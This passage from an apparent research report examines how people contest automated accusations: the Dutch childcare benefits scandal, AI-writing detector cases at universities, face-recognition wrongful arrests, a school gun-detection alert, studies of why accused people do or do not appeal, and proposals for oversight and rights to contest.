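The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance toward the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data.

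The model was only one source of false accusations. Investigators also suspected whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families connected to one agency in Eindhoven, and a better scoring model wouldn't have helped them.

The rule for recovering money then turned small faults into ruinous debts. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent must pay the other €2,000, but can prove paying only €1,500. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the €11,500 shown to have been paid, it would be €9,583 and the parent would owe €417. The tax authority instead held that a parent who hadn't paid the full contribution had no right to any benefit, and demanded the whole €10,000. A missing signature or receipt could have the same effect. If the authority also decided that the parent had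 acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused a normal payment plan.

Parents could object to the tax authority and then go to court. But for years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It thought the law left no room to reduce the repayment, however harsh the result, and that only parliament could change the law. Lower courts mostly followed, so a judge could see that a parent had paid most of the costs and still uphold the full debt.

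In October 2019 the Council of State decided that the tax authority could award a proportionate amount and had to consider the consequences of recovery. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant law, so the earlier strict reading had not been the only possible one. The earlier deference was reasonable in that Parliament had passed a strict law, and judges who soften laws they dislike weaken Parliament's authority. Parents in different cities would also have received different results if each court had gone its own way. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, however, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

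Judges also had incomplete evidence, because the tax authority withheld relevant documents in some of the Eindhoven cases. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but the authority didn't follow that advice for another two years.

In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The same month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and relief from many of their debts. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

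### Why individual appeals left the common error in place

Michigan's judges and Australia's tribunal members often recognised the mistakes but could correct only the case before them. More independent reviewers would have corrected more of the appealed cases, but would not have changed Michigan's logic trees or Australia's income averaging. The Dutch Council of State could change how the tax authority treated everyone, but it confirmed the existing rule, so appeals often failed to correct even the individual case. Each ruling also made the next parent less likely to win.

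Gilman argues that individual hearings can't deal with the scale of the harm automated systems cause, and that remedies arrive years late. The schemes in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands all support this, but they needed different remedies. Michigan and Australia needed someone with the duty to compare successful appeals and the authority to change the rule behind them, while the Netherlands needed a court willing to reconsider its own earlier rulings.

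Some mistakes affect only one person, and an ordinary appeal is enough to correct them. Joan's false travel record doesn't show that everyone else's is false. But if her office treats every unused ticket as a departure, the same mistake will affect other claimants, and the tribunal that hears her appeal has no way to find them.

### What inquiries and lawsuits can establish

A public inquiry can find out what officials knew and when. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Robodebt inquiry heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents. A tribunal member deciding one debt would never have seen the government's internal legal advice or the pattern of rulings that the department didn't appeal.

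Inquiries are worse at judging what officials should have understood at the time, because warnings look clearer once everyone knows how the scheme ended. In Michigan, the manager who led the MiDAS project testified that he and Geskey had investigated a reported tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and had found none. They may have investigated badly, or the evidence they looked at may have been misleading.

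An inquiry also doesn't necessarily produce an error rate. Australia reduced the averaged debts to zero without working out what each person owed. This was fair, since the government had no valid proof, but some people probably had been overpaid. Michigan's review of individual cases is much better evidence of the error rate, although the agency was judging its own work.

Lawsuits cover narrower questions than public inquiries. The Michigan appeals court considered whether two supervisors had broken a clearly established rule, not whether MiDAS was accurate. The settlement paid people without a trial, which might have examined how the system worked.

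Governments set up inquiries into schemes that have already failed, which makes it hard to tell what caused the failure. Suppose 5 of 100 fraud detection schemes fail badly enough to get an inquiry, and 4 of those 5 imposed sanctions before hearing from the accused. If 80 of the 100 schemes sanctioned people first, the failure rate is 5% both for those schemes (4 of 80) and for the rest (1 of 20). If only 40 did, the rate is 10% for those schemes (4 of 40) and less than 2% for the rest (1 of 60). The five inquiry reports would be the same in both cases, and they would make the practice look dangerous even if it had no effect on the failure rate.

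The evidence about appeals has the same problem. An agency that loses ten appeals, finds the faulty rule and corrects every affected case is unlikely to face a royal commission. The cases in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands therefore show that appeals can leave a shared error in place for years, but they don't show how often that happens. To estimate that, researchers would need to track what agencies do after losing appeals, including agencies whose schemes never caused a scandal.

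## Individual cases from universities and policing

Michigan's automated system could issue a fraud finding before anyone had read the claim. In universities and police forces, a lecturer, panel or detective normally looks at a flag before anyone fails a student or makes an arrest, and the case files record how that person responded to it.

### What AI-writing detectors get wrong

Much of the bad reputation of AI-writing detectors comes from a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell (2026) describes in *Who Wrote This?*. They ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, none of whom had used AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The detectors disagreed on the other 71 flagged essays, so an accuser and a student could each have found a detector that supported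 their side.

The leading detectors now rarely flag text written without AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human-written texts, and neither flagged any of them. But a sample of 200 can't rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 false flags at a university that screened 100,000 honest essays. The rate could also be higher among non-native speakers.

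The false positive rate depends heavily on which verdicts the university counts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors labelled very few of these essays "AI", but also counting GPTZero's "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

AI detectors are more likely to flag human writing if an AI has lightly edited it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors on abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after an AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Suppose that, of 1,000 students, 100 submit essays an AI wrote, 300 write their own and use AI to tidy the wording, as their university allows, and 600 use no AI. If a detector flags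 95% of the first group, 38% of the second and none of the third, it will produce 95 correct flags and 114 wrong ones, so 45% of its flags are correct.

Detectors may perform differently on student essays than on abstracts, and some universities forbid students from using AI even to tidy their writing. But a reviewer still has to find out what the student did with the AI, because the score doesn't show that. A score that indicates no AI use is also weak evidence, since detectors in the same study caught fewer than 4% of AI-written texts after software had disguised them.

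### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's AI detector. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that list nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

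These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. That allows at most 600 confirmed breaches without AI, or about 1,200 confirmed breaches altogether. With 1,500 dismissals, more than half of the referrals remain unexplained. The percentages conflict whatever the total is. Either the share of AI cases in the documents is too high, or a great many cases ended in something between a dismissal and a confirmed breach. So "a quarter dismissed" is not a reliable measure of the share of students whom the university wrongly accused.

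Australian Catholic University also said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Its staff instructions, *Introducing SAMMS*, warned that officers might return or dismiss cases that lacked adequate evidence. But Bergin saw emails indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. When a paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent another copy of the student's essay, without the highlighting.

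Students told Bergin they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked for notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript showed "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes this kept her from getting a graduate job. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, after knowing about its problems for more than a year.

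Careful review takes time that universities may not pay for. A tutor told UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, that markers get 30 minutes per essay but that a proper check for AI use takes about two hours.

### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) if their university rejects their appeal. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden on the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The university should give the student all relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and weigh that report against other evidence.

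OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a series of case summaries, describes what happened in five disputes:

| Evidence against the student | Problem with the university's review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector report and comparison with earlier essays | Panel didn't properly consider the student's planning, or share all the comparison evidence | Complaint upheld; the university then cleared the student |
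| Detector report and a poor viva (oral examination) | No evidence shared beforehand, and no chance to explain how the student had worked | Complaint upheld; OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| Student's admission of undeclared AI use | None that changed the result | Complaint rejected |
| Detector report, a supposed admission and outside help | Panel misreported the viva and didn't ask for drafts | Partly upheld; collusion finding reasonable |
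| Detector report and references that didn't exist | Panel didn't explain why it rejected the drafts and corrected sources | University offered a fresh decision |

The OIA accepted that the first panel had considered the essay itself as well as the flag. The student, who is autistic, had also told the university that the detector had flagged an earlier essay, which staff had accepted as genuine. If the detector was reacting to the student's normal style, a second flag added little evidence, and comparing the essay with unflagged ones could also be misleading. The planning notes did not have this problem because they recorded how the student had produced the work.

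In the fourth case, a non-native English speaker mentioned in the viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to translating and paraphrasing texts with AI. The OIA found the mistake because there was a full transcript. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) stresses another OIA finding, that the university never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

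A viva can supply new evidence, but it tests whether students understand the work, not whether they wrote it. Students may forget the details of their own essay after a few months, or may study an AI-written one the night before the viva. The OIA objected when a university relied on the viva alone.

### Students who went to court

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor reported him. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors his parents had tried, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

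The university's integrity officer then told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to "make their own decision". Each seems to have treated the other as the decision-maker. Newby appealed, but the appeal went to the same officer, who rejected it and said that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

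A New York judge annulled the finding in January 2026. The judge held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the officer had ignored the other detectors' results, and that an appeal to the same person was not meaningful. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser. According to Newsday, the university argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of experience. The judge did not decide who wrote the essay. Two clean detector reports are weak evidence of innocence, but when three reports disagree this badly, there is good reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

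The panel that heard the case against Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, didn't rely on an AI detector. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) explains that his graders found ideas from outside the course and several passages that exactly matched ChatGPT's answers to the exam questions. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) adds that the panel cited his irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. The panel unanimously found him responsible, and the university expelled him, which also ended his right to stay in the United States. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in October 2025, and a state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

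Yang's hearing was much better than Newby's appeal because he had an advocate, questioned witnesses and had known about the AI evidence for months. But the panel also trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and the graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's because they already suspected him. Any two answers to the same question are likely to overlap somewhat. Running the same comparison on other students' answers, preferably with graders who don't know who wrote which, would show how much. The courts didn't need to settle this, since they were reviewing whether the university had acted fairly and had substantial evidence, not whether they would have reached the same verdict.

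A Dutch judge checked the evidence personally. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose thesis bibliography contained false entries. The student said ChatGPT had introduced them while reorganising the list, and produced an earlier version without the errors. The examination board and an appeals board still found fraud, because the thesis cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography and both boards concluded that AI had invented them. The judge, at the Council of State, looked for the three sources online and found a match for each "after a simple search".

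The Council of State cleared the student but ruled against two others that summer. Its judges normally focus on whether a university followed its rules, and a review limited to that could have left the boards' mistake uncorrected. False references are strong evidence that AI was used on a bibliography, but much weaker evidence that it wrote the thesis. They can still contribute to a student's dismissal. A Dubai court upheld the dismissal of a master's student over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references, as Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*.

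According to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026), a teaching assistant at Yale picked out Thierry Rignol's exam from 72, partly because it was so long, and a professor then ran it through GPTZero. Yale repeatedly asked for the Word file behind his PDF. Rignol explained only at the hearing that he had used Apple's Pages, and sent that file an hour later. A Yale committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming" before it had ruled on the AI accusation. It later gave him an F for breaking the exam rules. Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* reports that a judge denied him an injunction but his lawsuit continues.

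It is odd to punish a student for withholding a file that didn't exist. Yale's complaint about the delay was fair, and one judge wondered why he hadn't mentioned Pages earlier. But being slow to cooperate is weak evidence of cheating, for the same reason that silence is weak evidence of benefit fraud.

### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

Robert Williams's case is one of the best documented wrongful arrests based on face recognition. The account below is his side, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) filed by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him. The city settled before the allegations were tested at trial.

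1. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and a security camera filmed him.
2. The following March, state police searched their photographs for the face in the footage. The search produced an old driving licence photo of Williams.
3. Detroit police put that photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the video. She picked Williams.
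4. A detective used the match and her choice to apply for an arrest warrant, leaving out facts that would have made the evidence look weaker. A magistrate approved it.
5. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong.

Several people reviewed the match, but none of them added independent evidence that Williams was the thief. The contractor's choice may have looked like independent evidence, but she knew the thief's face only from the footage that police had given the software, and if the image was too blurry for the software, it was probably too blurry for her as well.

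Even if a witness was at the scene, their identification is weaker evidence when a face search produced the suspect. Suppose a witness shown six photos picks the real culprit 80% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect one time in six, by guessing. If other evidence makes guilt 50% likely, the witness's choice raises that to 83%. But the software chooses suspects because they look like the culprit. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the same choice raises the probability only to 57%. A larger database will contain closer lookalikes.

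Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Metro Times reports that the settlement bars police from arresting someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. Police also may not hold a line-up based on a match alone. These rules are better than telling officers to be careful, because they require officers to find evidence that didn't come from the software.

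A summary by the ACLU (2024) lists further duties. Police must train investigators on the risks of face recognition, including higher error rates for people of colour. They must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and inform prosecutors if the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. It is still arguable how much other evidence is enough, since living near the shop, for example, would be true of thousands of people.

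In a more recent New York case, the witness had seen the culprit in person. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that a woman had accused a delivery man of exposing himself to her in a Manhattan building that February. Face recognition software returned Trevis Williams (no connection to the Detroit case) as a possible match, and she picked his photo from a line-up. Police arrested him in April, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away, and the case against him ended in July.

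The witness's description was the independent evidence, because she gave it before the software had suggested anyone, and it did not match Williams. The police instead relied on her later choice from photos that the software had helped to select.

### The Baltimore County alert

In October 2025 a reviewer's correct decision failed to reach the people who needed it. Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, used Omnilert, a system that looks for guns in camera footage. One Monday evening it flagged Taki Allen, a student who had been holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

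- 7:04 pm: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a safety officer from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: Police arrive, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that officers made Allen kneel and handcuffed him. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled.

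The review took about two minutes and got the right answer. But other administrators received the original alert at the same time as the reviewers, "for awareness purposes", so they could act on the accusation without seeing the correction. The school system says these administrators also receive cancellations. If so, sending one was not enough. Nobody had to confirm that the principal had read it, or check for a cancellation before calling the police. A county police officer was among the reviewers, but the precinct acted on the principal's report.

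The accusation also seems to have become more certain by the time it reached the police. Omnilert had asked people to check an image, while the police responded to a report of a person with a weapon. An officer who knew the report came from an unconfirmed alert might still have hurried to the school, but would have had a reason to ask whether anyone had reviewed it.

The state's education inspector general found no bias in the system and recommended more training, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector reported that Allen's hand movement, not the bag, triggered the alert. Training could help if it taught principals to call the central safety team first. A system that sent alerts only to the reviewers until they had decided would depend less on principals remembering to call, though it would delay the response to a real shooting by a minute or two.

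### How often does this happen?

These cases are weak evidence of how common wrongful accusations are. Universities keep misconduct proceedings confidential, and most students who accept a light penalty have little reason to go public. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, and suggests students may not bother to complain if the penalty was mild. Its figures also can't measure how much AI use universities miss.

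Successful appeals are more likely to appear in the news. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) covers a Houston student who won an appeal against an F. A student who lost the same appeal might not want to talk to a reporter, whether or not the accusation was true.

Metro Times counts at least three innocent Black people whom Detroit police arrested after false face recognition matches. That would be an error rate of at least 10% if police made 30 arrests using face recognition matches, but it could be as low as 0.1% if they made 3,000. The rate could be much higher if other innocent people pleaded guilty or never learned that software had picked them. Detroit's audit must cover every case in which a match helped obtain a warrant, so it could help establish the total number of arrests. For gun alerts, a school system would need to count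 those that reviewers cancelled without incident, as well as the one that ended with a student in handcuffs.

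## Interviews and surveys of people who were accused

Most accused people don't challenge the decision, and the records of courts, universities and platforms can't show why, because nobody opens a case file for a person who never appeals. Researchers have asked people what they would need to contest an automated accusation, and tested how they react to different kinds of appeal. Most participants only imagined being accused, so their answers are a better guide to what they would want than to what they would do.

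### What hosts wanted from a warning letter

The city of Amsterdam designed a model to help find homes that owners were illegally letting to tourists. When somebody reported an address, the model would estimate the probability of an illegal let, and officials would use the estimate to decide whether to investigate. As of January 2024, the city had not put the model into use. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used the model as the basis for interviews with 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes for short stays.

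Each host read an invented letter from their own city. It said that the housing department had found that the home was illegally rented, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The hosts then saw a description of the model and a list of the factors that had raised their score. The two largest were the street code and whether the person who reported the address was anonymous.

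All 21 first wanted to know why the system had picked them, which the list didn't show. One host asked whether the city was saying that they had broken the rules or only that they probably had, and added, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The complaint is reasonable, because nobody can rebut a street code, whereas a host could check the date of a supposed booking against a diary.

Hosts who imagined that they had broken the rules said they would accept a properly justified warning. Some questioned the model itself, but only when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, because they couldn't see how to prove that they hadn't. Hosts who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, since they didn't know what they would do with the information.

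Many hosts wanted help from a third party who understood both the law and the technology and knew about similar cases. One host would try to discredit the system only if other people received the same letter. A group can notice a repeated error that looks like bad luck to each member. The hosts generally preferred a human reviewer, and they agreed that they were not responsible for correcting the machine's mistakes. One host suggested that officials discuss the reasons with the person before issuing any warning.

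The researchers recruited hosts through online housing channels, posters at their university and personal contacts. Every host had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show what people with less education would ask for. But if these hosts couldn't use the list of factors, other people probably couldn't either. A few hosts also said they wouldn't have read the description of the model outside the interview.

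Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, ran nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that social media moderation had harmed (people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists). Two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about a friend's case. In their designs, participants asked for representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion. Like the Delft hosts, they wanted a process with people who would listen, but neither study tested whether such a process would correct more mistakes.

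### Does an appeal make a decision feel fairer?

The psychologist Tom Tyler has the best-known theory of why people want to be heard. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts, Tyler argued that people accept an authority's decisions more readily if the procedure seems fair, even when they lose. Tyler's later work describes four parts of a fair procedure:

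- *voice*, a chance to give your side before the decision;
- *neutrality*, the consistent and unbiased use of rules;
- *respect*, being treated politely and as someone with rights;
- *trust*, a belief that the decision-maker sincerely wants to do the right thing.

If this theory applies to automated accusations, people should find an unfavourable decision fairer when they can explain themselves. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs led participants to rate the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

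The setting may explain the result. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing the participants wrote could change the outcome. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment with a different result, in which people thought an algorithm had divided goods within a group more fairly if they could correct or appeal the division.

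But a lack of real influence can't fully explain why the appeals had no effect, because older studies found that voice made decisions seem fairer even when it came too late to change the outcome. Participants may also have doubted that anyone at the company would listen. Tyler's theory could account for that doubt, since trust is one of its four parts, but the theory becomes hard to test if a lack of trust can explain every case where voice has no effect.

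Other findings fit the theory better. According to *Fair and Responsible AI*, people consider a review less fair if the original decision-maker conducts it, which is a matter of neutrality. The Delft hosts asked for respect when they said they wanted an active listener, not a "nameless bureaucrat". Tyler's four parts describe what people ask for well. But none of these studies measured whether people actually accused by a machine accepted the accusation more readily after a fairer procedure, and the experiment closest to that situation found no benefit.

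An experiment on hiring suggests that people want appeals for more than correcting mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. Offering a human review after a rejection made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Involving a human in the original decision raised the likelihood by about 27 points, almost as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%.

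Appeals could rescue up to three times as many qualified applicants when a system wrongly rejects 30% of them as when it wrongly rejects 10%. Yet the job seekers valued being able to appeal about equally in both cases, with a difference of less than 3 points. They may value it for its own sake. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the job seekers may have doubted that appeals against a bad system would work, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. They may also not have worked out how many more mistakes an appeal could correct. Unlike a rejected applicant, who can apply elsewhere, Joan has only one benefit office.

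### Can a process feel fair and still be wrong?

People's satisfaction with a process is a poor measure of whether its decisions are right, though organisations often ask about it. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of moderation experts, said that efforts to make moderation work better are "often orthogonal" to efforts to change how people see it.

The style of an explanation can affect how fair a process seems. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found that people thought loan and insurance decisions were less fair when the explanation cited a similar past case than when it described what would have changed the result. But describing what would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation, may not help someone prove a decision wrong, so an office could make its decisions seem fairer without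 making its mistakes easier to challenge.

Acceptance can also harm innocent people, because someone who accepts a false accusation won't appeal and the mistake will stand. In the earlier example with 10,000 wrong sanctions, if politer letters persuaded half of the innocent appellants not to appeal, the office would receive fewer complaints, but a perfect reviewer would correct 1,000 mistakes instead of 2,000. Acceptance is useful when the person did break a rule, and Gonçalves et al. cite evidence that people who see a process as fair break fewer rules later.

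Appellants' satisfaction still matters, because being ignored is unpleasant whatever the result and people who expect to be ignored may not appeal. But people tend to like a process that gave them what they wanted, so an office that surveys appellants should make comparisons separately for those who won and those who lost. It also needs a separate measure of how often its decisions are right.

### Why most people don't appeal

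*Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Among those 475 people, 48% had appealed. Actual appeal rates can be far lower. Uploaders disputed 0.5% of YouTube's copyright claims, and people appealed roughly 7% of Michigan's fraud findings.

The survey probably overstates how often people appeal because it recruited through a website that collected complaints about moderation. Official figures probably understate how often innocent people appeal, because they also include guilty people, who had no good reason to. Because the people who appeal are so unrepresentative, *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that successful appeals can be used to set a limit on the number of mistakes but not to estimate it.

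Some of Myers West's respondents didn't know how to appeal, and others expected no answer. That expectation can be realistic. A Facebook user told CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, that they had appealed a suspension immediately and heard nothing for two weeks. During the *AppealMod* experiment, volunteer moderators in a large Reddit community answered only 60% of ordinary appeals.

That experiment also measured how many people drop an appeal when it takes a little more effort. Over four months in 2022, 880 people appealed against bans from r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Atreja and colleagues randomly chose 442 of them to fill in a form before a moderator would see their appeal. Of those 442 people, 311 gave up, although those who finished the form took a median of less than five minutes.

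Moderators granted 42 appeals in the group with the form and 48 among the 438 people without it. The form seems to have discouraged weaker appeals more than stronger ones, since people whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish. It worked somewhat like the fee Shavell proposed, but required effort instead of money. However, the numbers are small enough that the form could have stopped up to half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded. About two thirds of the people whose messages were not abusive also gave up.

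The appeal form suited guilty people better than innocent ones, because it asked which rule had led to their ban, why they had behaved as they did and how they might behave differently in future. Moderators also used appeals to give people a second chance, so a successful appeal didn't necessarily mean that the ban had been wrong.

In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the moderators' message had told them. So a person can receive a correct notice and still be unable to answer it. In another 4 of 88 cases, the message gave no reason. Some people receive no notice, like the Michigan claimants whose letters came back undelivered. Surveys about why people don't appeal will miss anyone who doesn't know about the accusation.

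Other people know they can appeal but don't want to take the risk. Another Facebook user told CHOICE that they stopped appealing when the company asked for a passport or driving licence, because they didn't trust it with the document. An appeal can also make things worse, as it can for British benefit claimants and YouTube uploaders. The Delft hosts said they would weigh the risks of an appeal, but none of these studies counted how many people didn't appeal because they were afraid. Others, like many people in the Dutch survey about automated decisions, don't know they have the right to appeal.

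### Are the people flagged most often the least able to appeal?

Some groups get flagged more often. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research by Instagram staff who found that the company's systems were 50% more likely to automatically disable the accounts of people of colour. They also describe how Facebook's software, enforcing a real-name rule, suspended Native American users with surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but Facebook changed the process only after users went to the press.

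*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports earlier findings that platforms moderate conservative, transgender and African-American users more often than others. Those findings don't measure how many decisions were wrong, because groups may differ in how often they break the rules or how often other users report them. The evidence of unequal errors is stronger for DWP's advances model, which wrongly flagged foreign nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

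There is less evidence about who is able to appeal. Huang and Grote argue that contesting a decision takes more statistical and specialist knowledge than following advice on how to get a better result, and that people's backgrounds affect the case they can build. Immigrants, for example, may not know how the local administration works. Atreja and colleagues suspect that their English-language form discouraged people with other first languages, but they collected no data on who gave up. Carolina Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studied activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users who had lost posts or accounts, and found serious gaps in the platforms' automated appeals. People who had recovered their accounts easily may have been less likely to take part in the study.

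These findings make it plausible that some groups are flagged more often and are also less able to appeal, but none of the studies followed the same people from flag to appeal. The pattern also may not hold for every group. Conservative users, for example, may be no less able to appeal than anyone else.

Appeal figures can hide a difference in wrongful sanctions between two groups when the group wrongly sanctioned more often is less likely to appeal. Suppose an office screens 10,000 innocent people in each group. It wrongly sanctions 1% of the first group, of whom 20% appeal, and 2% of the second, of whom 10% appeal. Each group brings 20 appeals. If all of them succeed, the office will see the same number of successful appeals from each group, although 80 innocent people in the first group and 180 in the second remain sanctioned. To find the difference, the office would have to review a sample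 of the sanctions that nobody appealed and compare the results by group.

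## Proposed designs for review and appeal

Researchers and regulators have proposed many changes, including checking a sample of the sanctions that nobody appealed. Some would place duties on the organisation before it accuses anyone, and others would give the accused person more means to respond afterwards.

### Duties on the organisation

In 2008, the legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed an early plan called *technological due process*. She had studied benefit software that changed the rules by accident. Colorado's system, for example, violated state and federal law by applying income limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme.

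Citron wanted independent policy experts to write test cases, and agencies to run them before launching the software and after every change of policy. A test case about a student who earns nothing for half the year and then starts a job would have shown Australian officials that averaging income creates false debts. But those officials had ignored legal advice, and they might have ignored a failed test too. Citron also wanted the software to keep an *audit trail*, a record of every fact and rule behind each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

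Citron also objected to the way American courts weigh the cost of a safeguard. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine the software and the claimant has lost $2,000. The examination isn't worth the money for that case alone, but if it uncovers a fault that would cost 500 claimants $2,000 each, correcting it prevents $1 million in losses.

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms (not the legal commentator who wrote about Horizon), went further in 2022. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people do this oversight badly and that the promise of it makes a faulty system easier to adopt. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system starts. HMRC could have offered its 2024 pilot as evidence, but the rollout used different staff,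 a different letter and a later payroll check. Such evidence should therefore lapse when the procedure changes.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. The last two are easy to overlook. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In an experiment the paper describes, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training such people to understand the software better would not change that priority.

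### Rights for the accused

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban sorted rights to contest a decision into four types, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. A law can spell out the details in advance or leave them to whoever applies it. It can also create only a procedure, or add grounds on which the person is entitled to win. Here is how each type might read for Joan:

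| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | She may object within 30 days, and the office must answer within 28 | The same, and the office must reverse if it can't prove the departure |
| Details left open | She may contest the decision | She may contest a decision based on inaccurate data |

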